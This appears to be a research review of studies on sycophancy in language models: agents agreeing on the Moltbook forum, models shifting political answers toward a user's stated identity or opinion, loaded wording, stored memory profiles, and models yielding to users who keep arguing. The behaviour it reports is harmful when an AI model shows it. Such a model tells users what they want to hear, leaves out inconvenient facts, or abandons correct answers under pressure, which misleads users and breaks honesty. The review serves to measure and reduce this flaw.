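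|---|---|---|
| First reply agrees | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| First reply challenges | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| Thread contains at least one challenge | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| No challenge after the first agreeing reply | 44.7% | 83.6% |

The gap is not explained by Moltbook's shorter threads, which leave less room for a challenge. Among threads with at least three usable replies, 65.5% on PTT and 27.8% on Moltbook contained a challenge. Of individual replies, 67.4% on Moltbook agreed and 10.0% challenged, compared with 50.1% and 26.2% on PTT. The difference in challenging replies is less certain. When Hua and colleagues corrected the coding for errors that human annotators had found, PTT's share of challenging replies ranged from 1.0 to 2.4 times Moltbook's. PTT's share of threads containing a challenge remained higher after every correction, at 1.5 to 3.6 times Moltbook's.

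The Moltbook sample is small, with 239 relevant replies in 61 threads, and its posts differ from those on PTT. Half of the PTT threads come from a board about relationships. When agents criticised other agents, they cited a quotation or document in 36.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% when people discussed partners, friends or colleagues. Readers have more reason to agree with a criticism that comes with evidence. PTT also lets people mark a comment as approving or disapproving, which may encourage open disagreement.

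Even so, agents on Moltbook seem to challenge one another less than people on PTT do. But these agreement rates include both echoing and agreement from agents that already held the same view.

Shared views are a particular concern when models answer models, because two agents that run on the same model may agree without either following the other. There is little information about which models the agents run on. Only 1.5% of the agents in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data name a model in their profile, and 89.0% of those name Claude.

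### Whether the tone of replies follows the post

Moltbook's overall tone is mild. Brach and colleagues classified 66.6% of posts as neutral and 19.5% as positive. They suggest that the reason may be the models' training, which usually discourages hostile language. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that comments on Moltbook are less toxic than human comments on Reddit, although the threads covered different subjects.

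Agents' replies to negative messages must differ from their replies to positive ones to show that the agents adapt to what they read. A mild tone alone does not show this. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) compared the two kinds of replies in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, using almost 1.5 million comments. In the last column below, a negative reply scores −1, a neutral one 0 and a positive one +1.

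| Message answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies | Mean tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.67% | 53.36% | 16.97% | −0.13 |
| Neutral | 17.37% | 55.64% | 27.00% | +0.10 |
| Positive | 11.34% | 43.58% | 45.08% | +0.34 |

The tone of the replies clearly follows that of the message. On a scale that spans two points, the mean is 0.46 higher for replies to positive messages than for replies to negative ones, and the mean for replies to neutral messages is about midway between.

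Ben chaabane and colleagues emphasise that most replies to negative messages are neutral, and they interpret this as agents damping down negativity. But replies to neutral messages are neutral about as often. When the team shuffled the replies at random, 53.7% of those paired with negative messages were still neutral, almost the same as before. The neutral majority is therefore typical of Moltbook comments in general. The shuffle did reduce the share of negative replies to negative messages, from 29.7% to 19.6%, so agents match a negative tone more often than the overall mix of comments would produce by chance. The most active tenth of agents contribute to this matching, since the unshuffled share falls to 23.5% without them.

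Dube and colleagues reached a seemingly conflicting conclusion, that agents redirect emotion instead of echoing it. Fear was the most common emotional response to angry, disgusted and sad posts. But their classifier labelled 42.6% of all emotional text on the site as fear, so fear should be a common response to almost anything. Their data also show some matching, at least for joy, which made up 43.2% of emotional replies to joyful posts but only 26.3% of emotional text overall.

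A comment can match a post's tone while opposing its stance. Feng and colleagues found that the share of hostile comments rose from 3.6% under ordinary posts to 13.7% under hostile ones, and from 11.1% to 25.9% when the first comment was hostile, an effect they call contagion. But a hostile comment under a hostile post may well attack the post rather than agree with it.

Agents also complain without any such provocation. In February, automated posts that claimed to create digital tokens flooded the site. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them complained about it, some in communities that the flood had not reached. These agents were enforcing a norm about what belongs on the site. But most of their complaints were about a general nuisance, which is easier to criticise than the opinion of an agent they are answering.

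### Whether any influence lasts

The strongest evidence against mutual influence comes from Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. Each time an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's own posts before and after the comment, using windows of, for example, 20 posts on each side. If v* represents the meaning of the post as a list of numbers (an embedding), the influence of the interaction is

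Δ = S(after, v*) − S(before, v*),

where S is the average similarity between the agent's posts and v*. On average Δ was close to zero, and its distribution largely overlapped with the one for random posts that the agent had not commented on. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

This result is compatible with strong echoing in the comments themselves. An agent could side with every post it answered and then return to its usual subjects. This might happen because OpenClaw, which Dube and colleagues inspected, discards what an agent has read after each session unless the agent saves a note. The measure also tracks subject matter more than stance, so posts for and against a plastics ban would probably have similar embeddings.

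Votes are the other possible source of influence, and the two main studies appear to disagree about their effect. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with the personas declared in their profiles. After an agent's most upvoted post, its posts became less like its persona in 71.0% of 9,214 cases, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as agents drifting from their identities in response to reward.

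Li and colleagues tested whether agents moved towards their own popular posts and away from their unpopular ones. The results were almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random, so the votes seemed to make no difference. Feng and colleagues made no such comparison for persona drift. In their data, agents' posts and comments became less like their personas over time anyway, with average similarity falling from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. New agents often begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction resembles a profile. Time is therefore a likelier explanation for the drift than upvotes. In any case, an agent can move away from its persona without moving towards someone else's view.

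### Who is behind the accounts

Moltbook records AI-to-AI exchanges only if its agents act by themselves, and many do not. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervene. Because OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, regular posting suggests that an agent runs unattended, and irregular posting that a person prompts it. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had regular timing and 54.8% had highly irregular timing.

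Moltbook's shutdown after a security breach provided some support for this method. The site was offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts came back first, as one would expect if people were paying attention to them.

But irregular timing can also come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study. Many took actions less than a minute apart and then went silent, which suggests scripts rather than people typing. Li's percentages also cover only posts, so the share of replies that people requested is unknown. An owner can tell an agent to support a particular post, just as a Reddit user can ask a chatbot for a supportive comment.

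Many accounts may also share an owner. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every one of 106,916 linked accounts on X (formerly Twitter) was linked to only one agent. Shared ownership is still possible, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked ones had a default picture and no description. Even if no accounts shared an owner, the comments would be concentrated, because four accounts wrote 32% of those in Li's data. If a few scripts produce much of the agreement on the site, its millions of comments provide far less evidence than millions of independently written comments would.

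### Giving the same agent opposite posts

A proper test would show the same agent two posts that take opposite sides, such as one arguing that agents should always obey their owners and another arguing that they should sometimes refuse. The posts should differ only in stance and contain no evidence, and a neutral post would provide a baseline.

The researchers would keep the agent's model, personality file and instructions fixed and clear its memory between posts. They would also have to require a reply to every post, because agents on the live site choose what to answer and may choose posts they already agree with.

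Moltbook's records don't show whether agents treat people and other agents differently, or how much of their agreement depends on the site's rules. An experiment could test the first by attributing the same posts to a person in half of the trials, and the second by removing the instruction to be polite.

No published study of Moltbook appears to have run this test, although laboratory experiments on conformity among agents do control what each agent reads. The test should not be difficult to run, because OpenClaw is open source and Moltbook's instruction files have been archived. Researchers could run the agents on a private copy of the site, where no outside owner or script could interfere.

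## Experiments that change only the user's politics or opinion

Researchers have run paired comparisons like this on chatbots since 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues put short user biographies before political questions and found that models tended to give the answer the user would prefer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reported that both increasing the size of Google's PaLM models and training them to follow instructions made them do this more on questions without correct answers. Those models are long out of date, but most later experiments follow the same design.

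In these experiments, the question stays the same and only one cue about the user changes. The cue may be a political identity, an opinion on the question, or wording that hints at one. Identity is the cleanest cue for measuring echoing because it contains no argument. If a model answers a question about gun control differently when told that the user is a conservative, the change isn't a response to new information about gun control.

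### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their main set of questions was the 500 on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed most in a large American opinion survey. Some prompts contained only the question. Others began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with a different identity. For each question, they checked whether the model's answer was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans' answers in the survey.

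| Identity stated in the prompt | Questions answered more like Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher | Within 5 points of "None" for every model |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models went from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. Some of this shift may come from instruction-following, since a model could treat "As a conservative Republican" as a request to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but doubt it is the whole explanation.

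Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, used a less ambiguous cue. They told 21 models, in Portuguese, that the user identified with the political left or with the political right. The models then rated each statement in 56 opposing pairs about Brazilian politics from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score is the rating of the right-wing statement minus that of the left-wing one, so it ranges from −4 to +4.

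All 21 models moved towards the user's side, often by more than the models differed from each other when the prompt did not mention a user. The models moved most on the economy and public security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models did not move significantly more or less than smaller ones.

The ranking of the models is less reliable. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B moved the least, but it also agreed with more than 90% of the statements, whoever was asking. A model that agrees with both statements in a pair scores about zero for every user, so its steady score is not evidence that it is unaffected by users' views.

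Models may also guess a user's politics from other personal details. To test this, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, built POLI-SHIFT, a dataset that combines 2,700 user biographies with survey questions on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The biographies vary in ideology, race, gender, age and education. In the eight models with enough usable answers, ideology had by far the largest effect. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) on a five-point scale. The other details had small and inconsistent effects, so these models adapt mainly to politics that users declare.

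### Identity and opinion as separate cues

People often give their opinion on an issue without naming their political group. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of political identity and opinion separately on 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items containing evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing position, and asked each model for an opinion of up to 200 words. The prompt could also include a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion on the news item, both, or neither. Three AI judges scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

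All 13 models moved towards the user's stated identity. Most also moved towards the stated opinion, but the models that followed one cue most tended to follow the other least. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B's replies differed by 4.6 points between left-wing and right-wing identities, and by 10.3 points between left-wing and right-wing opinions. For Kimi-K2.5, the identity gap was 15.8 points and the opinion gap was −5.2, meaning that it moved away from the user's opinion, whether left-wing or right-wing.

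Fu and colleagues do not explain Kimi's reversal. The model may have treated a request for an opinion as a request for the opposing view when the user's own opinion appeared below the article. Whatever the reason, a test that used only stated opinions would have rated Kimi as independent of its users.

The identity gaps may overstate echoing. Some models shifted less to the right when the user belonged to the most conservative group than when the user belonged to a more moderate conservative group. Fu and colleagues found that in those replies the models were commenting on the most conservative group from outside instead of speaking as a member of it. This suggests that some of the larger shifts came from models writing in the user's voice, which is more like role-play than agreement.

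The two cues also appeared in different places, the identity in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) and the opinion in the user's message. Swapping their positions in two models left both effects statistically significant, so placement cannot be the only cause in those models. This does not show that the negative correlation across all 13 models would hold after the swap.

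Giving the models both the user's political identity and the user's opinion moved them by less than the sum of the separate effects. When the two conflicted, the models sometimes moved toward the identity rather than the opinion. Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right when a user from a group called Committed Conservatives expressed a left-wing opinion. People who disagree with their own side on an issue may therefore get their side's usual position from the model.

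### Topics, refusals and who gets an answer

Most of these experiments leave out refusals, but a model can also treat users differently by answering only some of them. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems and treated refusals as a separate result. In most conversations, the user revealed a view on a topic over seven messages, asked a question about it and pressed twice for a direct answer. When the system took a position, two AI judges scored it from 0 to 10. A reply that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

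On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases.

| System | Answers refused | Mean position, lowest to highest across types of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No position taken |

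The evidence of echoing is strongest for GPT-5.5 because it nearly always answered. The results for DeepSeek, Mistral, Grok and Claude are each based on 65 to 178 answers out of about 750, and the users who got an answer may not be typical. When Timoneda filled in the missing answers with the values least favourable to his finding, only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion remained.

Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those positions were liberal and some conservative, so the main difference was in how often it took a position. Scoring every refusal as a neutral 5 would hide this difference.

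How far the answers shifted depended as much on the topic as on the system. All six systems moved strongly towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, including those that refused nearly every question on abortion. Four of them gave almost identical answers on climate change to sceptics and to people who accept the evidence, and all six condemned Nazism even when the user sympathised with it. The systems can evidently adapt to a user, but something in their design or training limits this on some subjects.

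Grok 4.3 was the main exception on climate change. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong sceptics. But it also averaged only 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the evidence. The echo effect is the gap between those two groups, which is 1.57 points. The other 1.29 points of the drop occurred whichever side the user took, so echoing does not explain them.

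Timoneda also had the users in the abortion conversations raise gun control for the first time. Only Grok's answers followed the politics implied by the users' views on abortion. An earlier release, Grok 3, had moved towards both sides on abortion, scoring 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moves towards conservatives but gives liberals answers slightly below the midpoint. With refusals scored as 5, the two releases have similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72, despite this difference.

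These studies use different scales. Dividing each gap between opposed users by the length of its scale gives a rough comparison.

| Study and cue | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, stated ideology, eight models | 15% to 37% |
| Fu and colleagues, stated identity, 13 models | 20% to 79% |
| Fu and colleagues, stated opinion, 13 models | −26% to 52% |
| Timoneda, view on abortion, GPT-5.5 | 36% |
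| Timoneda, view on pineapple pizza, six systems | 34% to 87% |
| Timoneda, view on climate change, GPT-5.5 | Less than 1% |

On contested political questions, gaps of a sixth to a third of the scale are common. The highest figures from Fu and colleagues probably include some replies that the model wrote in the user's voice.

### Loaded terms and slanted questions

A user can also reveal a position through the wording of a question. POLI-SHIFT includes pairs of questions that differ only in their terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across ten models, answers to the paired questions differed by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale, in the direction associated with the term. The effect was largest on Gaza and gun control and smallest on immigration.

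Changing the terms reversed which side the seven open-weight (downloadable) models supported in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs but only 9.8% of free-text pairs. For the three closed models, the figures were 7.3% and 1.2%. Multiple-choice questionnaires may therefore exaggerate how often models change sides in ordinary replies, although the free-text figure also depended heavily on which AI judge scored the answers.

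Slanted premises had a larger average effect, 1.14 points. One version of an immigration question might mention pressure on public services and the other economic growth. This result is weaker evidence of echoing because a premise gives the model a reason to answer differently. The multiple-choice version also asked for agreement with two separately written statements, so a model that tends to agree with anything would appear to follow both sides. As Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, the difference does not isolate a change in the model's view of the policy.

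The laboratories' tests mostly vary the slant of the prompt too. According to Timoneda, OpenAI published a test in October 2025 that used about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants and graded the answers for bias. Anthropic's test, published the following month, uses paired prompts that request opposing positions and compares how a model handles them. It also compares refusal rates, and covers competitors' models as well as Claude.

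A model could do well on Anthropic's test by helping both sides equally well and still tell each user what they wanted to hear. Timoneda notes that neither Anthropic's published test nor OpenAI's written rules for its models cover how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

### Whether models follow the left and the right equally

The largest reported difference between left and right comes from Törnberg and Schimmel. By their measure of distance from each party's answers, the models moved 8.0 times as far for the conservative Republican as for the progressive Democrat. The ratio is smaller when measured by the share of Democratic-leaning answers, which changed by 28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative identity and 10 to 17 for the progressive one.

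Part of the remaining difference arises because the models already answered more like Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions, so they had less room to move left than right. Relative to the room available, the two shifts are nearly equal. Using the middle of each range, the progressive identity moved the models about 58% of the way to 100%, and the conservative identity moved them about 61% of the way to zero.

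Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models were accommodating an assumed asker even when the prompt gave no identity. In a follow-up, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models chose the answer favoured by Democrats 75% of the time when no identity was stated, not far below the 87% when the person was identified as a progressive Democrat. When asked to describe the unidentified person, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

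Naming a more ordinary user did not remove much of the models' left-wing lean, which suggests that the imagined academic did not cause most of it. On the 30 most divisive questions, telling the models that an "ordinary American" or a retiree was asking moved their answers less than a tenth as far to the right as the conservative identity did. The models may also have predicted that the unnamed person would want the answer the models themselves would choose.

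Another argument in the paper is that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80. But the shift is measured from the starting point, so if every model ended up in about the same place, those that started further left would automatically have moved further. For this reason, and because there were only six models, the correlation adds little evidence.

Most of the models in the Brazilian study also moved further for right-wing users. Soares and colleagues warn that the study's right-wing statements may have been harder to endorse. Grok 4.1, the only model that started to the right of the midpoint, moved further to the left than to the right, which fits the idea that a model has more room to move away from the side it starts on.

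Other results point the opposite way or show little difference. In POLI-SHIFT, loaded terms and slanted premises moved answers 0.74 points towards the side that liberal users' biographies also favoured, and only 0.23 points towards the other. The neutral questions came from election surveys and had different wording, so they may not mark the exact middle. On abortion, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 with users who had revealed nothing, and its answers were 1.6 points higher at the liberal end and 2.0 points lower at the conservative end. Timoneda calls this unequal treatment because liberals got strongly liberal answers and conservatives got moderate ones. That difference comes mainly from the model's liberal lean, since its answers moved about as far for each side.

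These experiments do not show that language models in general follow conservatives more readily than liberals, though individual systems can favour one side, as Grok 4.3 appears to on abortion.

### Conclusions, arguments and vocabulary

Törnberg and Schimmel, and Soares and colleagues, had models choose from a fixed list of answers. Their results show that the models' conclusions changed, but not whether a longer reply would have left out inconvenient facts. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026), La Banca writes that the models in the Brazilian study omitted facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's views, but the study did not measure this, because each answer was a single rating such as "agree".

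The 200-word replies that Fu and colleagues collected are better evidence. Their judges also recorded whether each reply treated only one position as defensible and whether it left out one side's facts or arguments.

| Information about the user | One position treated as the only defensible one | One side's facts or arguments left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
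| Identity and opinion | 49% | 39% |

The arguments a reply includes therefore shift along with its conclusion. When users gave only an identity, most replies still covered both sides, even though the replies' overall stance had moved. Such a reply can look balanced to a reader who hasn't seen what a user from the other camp received. The judges are imperfect, and their average stance scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 in a check of 100 replies.

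Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) illustrate this selection in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a small study of ChatGPT. They gave ChatGPT four statements typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, through custom instructions (a standing note about the user) or through its memory. Then they asked it eight questions, most of them on other subjects.

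When asked for three things that would improve the world, ChatGPT with Democratic custom instructions recommended universal education, action on climate change, and peace and human rights. With Republican custom instructions, it recommended strong families and communities, innovation without too much regulation, and secure borders. Neither set of instructions mentioned climate change or immigration. ChatGPT's priorities changed more than its account of the facts. All versions described similar environmental, economic and social harms when asked directly how climate change affects the world.

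Vocabulary also changed, with "local" and "economy" more common in Republican versions and "global" and "democracy" more common in Democratic ones. But word overlap doesn't capture these differences well. The two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, shared an average of 23% of their combined vocabulary, while the Republican and Democratic versions that both used memory shared 24%. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions only once per version, so some of the differences between single answers are probably due to chance.

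### Questions, statements and "right?"

The form of a sentence can change how often a model agrees, even on subjects unrelated to politics. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about each option in 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only "yes" or "no". A model with a firm preference would say yes to one option and no to the other, so it would agree 50% of the time.

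| Form of the question | Neutral question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed first | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by 21 to 30 percentage points. Part of this increase may come from a difference in meaning. A model could read the "maybe?" version as a question about whether Luna is possibly the better name, and could reasonably say yes for both names. "Right?" lowered agreement by 17 points compared with a neutral question about whether to go with Luna, but by only 1 point compared with a neutral prompt that listed both names.

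In most families, adding "right?" to a question is less effective at getting newer models to agree than older ones. With the first form of question, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. But the newer models still agree more often when the user states a preference plainly. Writing "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on a choice. Newer models seem to respond less favorably to one way of seeking agreement without having become less inclined to agree.

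*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared how models reply to questions and to statements. The researchers wrote 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into statements, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced..."). AI judges then scored the replies of three models for agreement, flattery and similar behaviour. Scores were close to zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for the other forms. Some of this gap is built into the measure, because a plain question contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

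Models were more sycophantic when a claim was presented as a belief than as a plain statement, and slightly more so when it was presented as a conviction than as a belief. The first difference was 0.86 on the scale of the team's statistical model, and the second was 0.10. Attaching the claim to a person therefore seems to matter much more than how sure that person sounds. Models were also somewhat more sycophantic in response to "I believe" than to "the user believes".

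Dubois and colleagues then tested whether rewriting reduces sycophancy. Their statistical model's estimates imply the following changes in the odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with an ordinary request to respond.

| Remedy | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | −46% |
| Having the model turn the user's statement into a question, then answer it | −62% |
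| Having a second model write the question, so that the answering model sees only that | −81% |

The last method probably works best because it hides the user's opinion from the model that answers. Giving the model its own identity seems less promising. When Fu and colleagues assigned political personas to five models, the personas changed the models' starting positions but had almost no effect on how far users could shift those positions.

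Users can rewrite their prompts as questions, or ask for the arguments on both sides, as Zanoni Dias, a researcher on the Brazilian study, recommended to La Banca. Neither Parikh nor Dubois and colleagues used political questions, so the size of the benefit for such questions is unknown. Rewriting is also harder to apply to forum replies, because the model has to read the post it is replying to, whereas it can answer "Should governments ban single-use plastics?" without knowing what the user thinks.

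## Long conversations and stored user profiles

Regular chatbot users reveal their views gradually, often without naming a party or giving an opinion on the question they later ask. The model may receive the full text of earlier exchanges (the conversation history) or a short summary of what the user has revealed that the system adds to later prompts (a stored profile). A profile that describes the user as conservative could work like the identity cues in single-exchange experiments, except that the user may not know the prompt includes it. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it "memory-induced sycophancy" when a stored belief or political stance influences an answer that should be neutral.

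Jain and colleagues tested the effect of context with real conversations. They recruited 38 students at US colleges (17 liberal, 10 moderate and 11 conservative). For two weeks, the students used GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged 90 queries and 34,416 tokens. The team then asked several models new questions, with and without each student's context.

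### Personal advice

The advice questions were ten dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had judged the original poster to be at fault in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies. In a check of 300 replies, it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

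| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

In three of the models, a user profile had a much larger effect than the conversation history it was extracted from. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer.

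The team also tried synthetic context, made by joining unrelated ChatGPT conversations about facts and writing tasks until they matched the length of a student's history. This raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Much of the effect of conversation history in these models may therefore be unrelated to the user. Llama's figures are the least certain because long contexts sometimes made it produce gibberish, so the team had to exclude 38% of the real histories and 55% of the synthetic ones for that model.

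The changes in the table come from a regression that lets the effect of context vary with gender and politics. As the equation is written, each estimate, strictly speaking, describes only participants who were neither men nor liberals, of whom there were only eight. The effect did not differ significantly between groups, but a sample of 38 could easily miss a moderate difference.

### From conversation to inferred politics to explanation

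Advice about a personal conflict tests whether a model gives the user approval more than whether it echoes the user's viewpoint. The political part of the study tests echoing more closely, and it measured each step between a conversation and a changed answer.

The conversations were mostly about coursework, writing, technical help and everyday advice. Jain and colleagues gave each history to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini and asked for a best guess at the student's politics. The student then rated the guess from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model had declined to guess. Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess as accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%.

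Both models also explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including abortion, immigration and taxes. They did this once with the student's history and once without it. Students saw the two explanations together in random order and rated how similar each was to their own views, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 4 (very similar). Each student rated five pairs per model, for a total of 190 pairs per model.

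Students gave the two explanations different ratings in 48% of pairs, but adding the history did not by itself bring the explanations significantly closer to their views. For a student whose politics the model had not guessed, the estimated effect was +0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Each additional point of accuracy in the guess raised the similarity rating by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini, both significant increases. Explanations were therefore closer to the student's views when the model guessed very accurately than when it made no guess, by 0.40 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

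This fits the idea that a model must work out a user's politics before it can mirror them, but the evidence that the models did this is indirect. They guessed users' politics in response to a separate prompt, and may not have done so while writing the explanations.

Rating habits could also explain some of the association. A student who tends to give high ratings would probably rate both the guess and the explanations highly. The published equation has no term for how students with accurate guesses rated the explanations written without their history, so this tendency would appear as mirroring. Relating the accuracy of the guess to the difference between each student's ratings of the explanations written with and without their history would avoid the problem.

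With this sample, the negative result also cannot rule out a noticeable effect of history, even when the model cannot guess the user's politics. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.65 around the estimate of +0.18 for Claude. The team did not test stored profiles on political questions, although profiles had the largest effects on advice.

A sample of 38 participants is enough to show that a profile can change some models' advice by tens of percentage points, but too small to estimate how common political mirroring is among chatbot users or which conversation topics cause it. All the participants were students, and GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the replies in every history, including the histories given to other models.

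### What memory systems keep

GPT-5.1, the newest model in that study, was the only one that showed no significant change with either kind of user context. But later models can still be sensitive to stored opinions. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which extract short notes from a conversation and supply them to the model later.

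The team, from the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user defended a wrong answer to a science or medical question, or a moral choice that most people reject. They then asked the model the same question. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the conversation but answered as the user did with it. The results for GPT-5.2 follow.

| Context given to the model | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
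|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Mem0's notes on the moral conversations averaged only 47 tokens. They probably had such a large effect because Mem0 tends to record the user's claim and leave out the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's moral view and 42.1% when it had criticised it. If the user accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. Replacing the notes with a summary of what both speakers had said reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%.

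Bensal and colleagues also separated the content of the notes from the way the prompt presented them, which the 38-participant study could not do. On the moral questions, the rate was 12.6% for the full conversation with a minimal prompt and 21.4% for the same conversation presented as stored memories. For notes, the corresponding rates were 27.7% and 31.2%. Both the selection of material and its presentation as memories therefore raised the rate.

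A stored opinion can also improve an answer. When the user had been right, the notes corrected 72% to 87% of the model's original wrong answers to moral questions. The models appear to give weight to the user's recorded view whether or not it is correct. On a political question with no agreed answer, this would look like echoing, but the benchmark contains no such questions.

Commercial chatbots may store some views more readily than others. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had trouble getting ChatGPT to save the opinions they wanted to test. In the account with Democratic views, ChatGPT took eight messages to save support for abortion rights, then saved support for diversity programmes and gun control at the first mention. In the Republican account, it saved nothing after 20 messages against diversity programmes and ten expressing concern about vaccination. It argued against both positions and saved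 them only when told to remember them. The difference could be chance, since there was only one account for each side, but if chatbots do store some views less readily, they would personalise their replies less for users who hold those views.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows that larger trials of memory are feasible. The trial randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot with no personal information, one with memories of earlier sessions, or one with a profile based on a survey. Over five days of conversations about relationships, repeated use changed people's perceptions of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness more than personalisation did. The trial measured users' attitudes but not the chatbot's stance. Adding political questions to a trial of this size would give a much better estimate of mirroring than a study of 38 students can.

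### Users who keep arguing

In a long conversation, a model can also change its answer because the user refuses to accept it. Unlike drift in conversations between agents, this pressure comes from a person with a fixed position.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a five-turn test of 17 models. In its debate setting, each model had to defend an assigned position on each of 100 questions while the user repeated the same sentence of disagreement. OpenAI's o3-mini held its position for an average of 4.97 turns, GPT-4o for 4.67, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B for only 0.83. The chat models gave way much sooner when the user's question assumed a stereotype (after 0.72 to 2.73 turns) or a false claim (1.45 to 3.21), but in those settings the user also offered anecdotes and other support.

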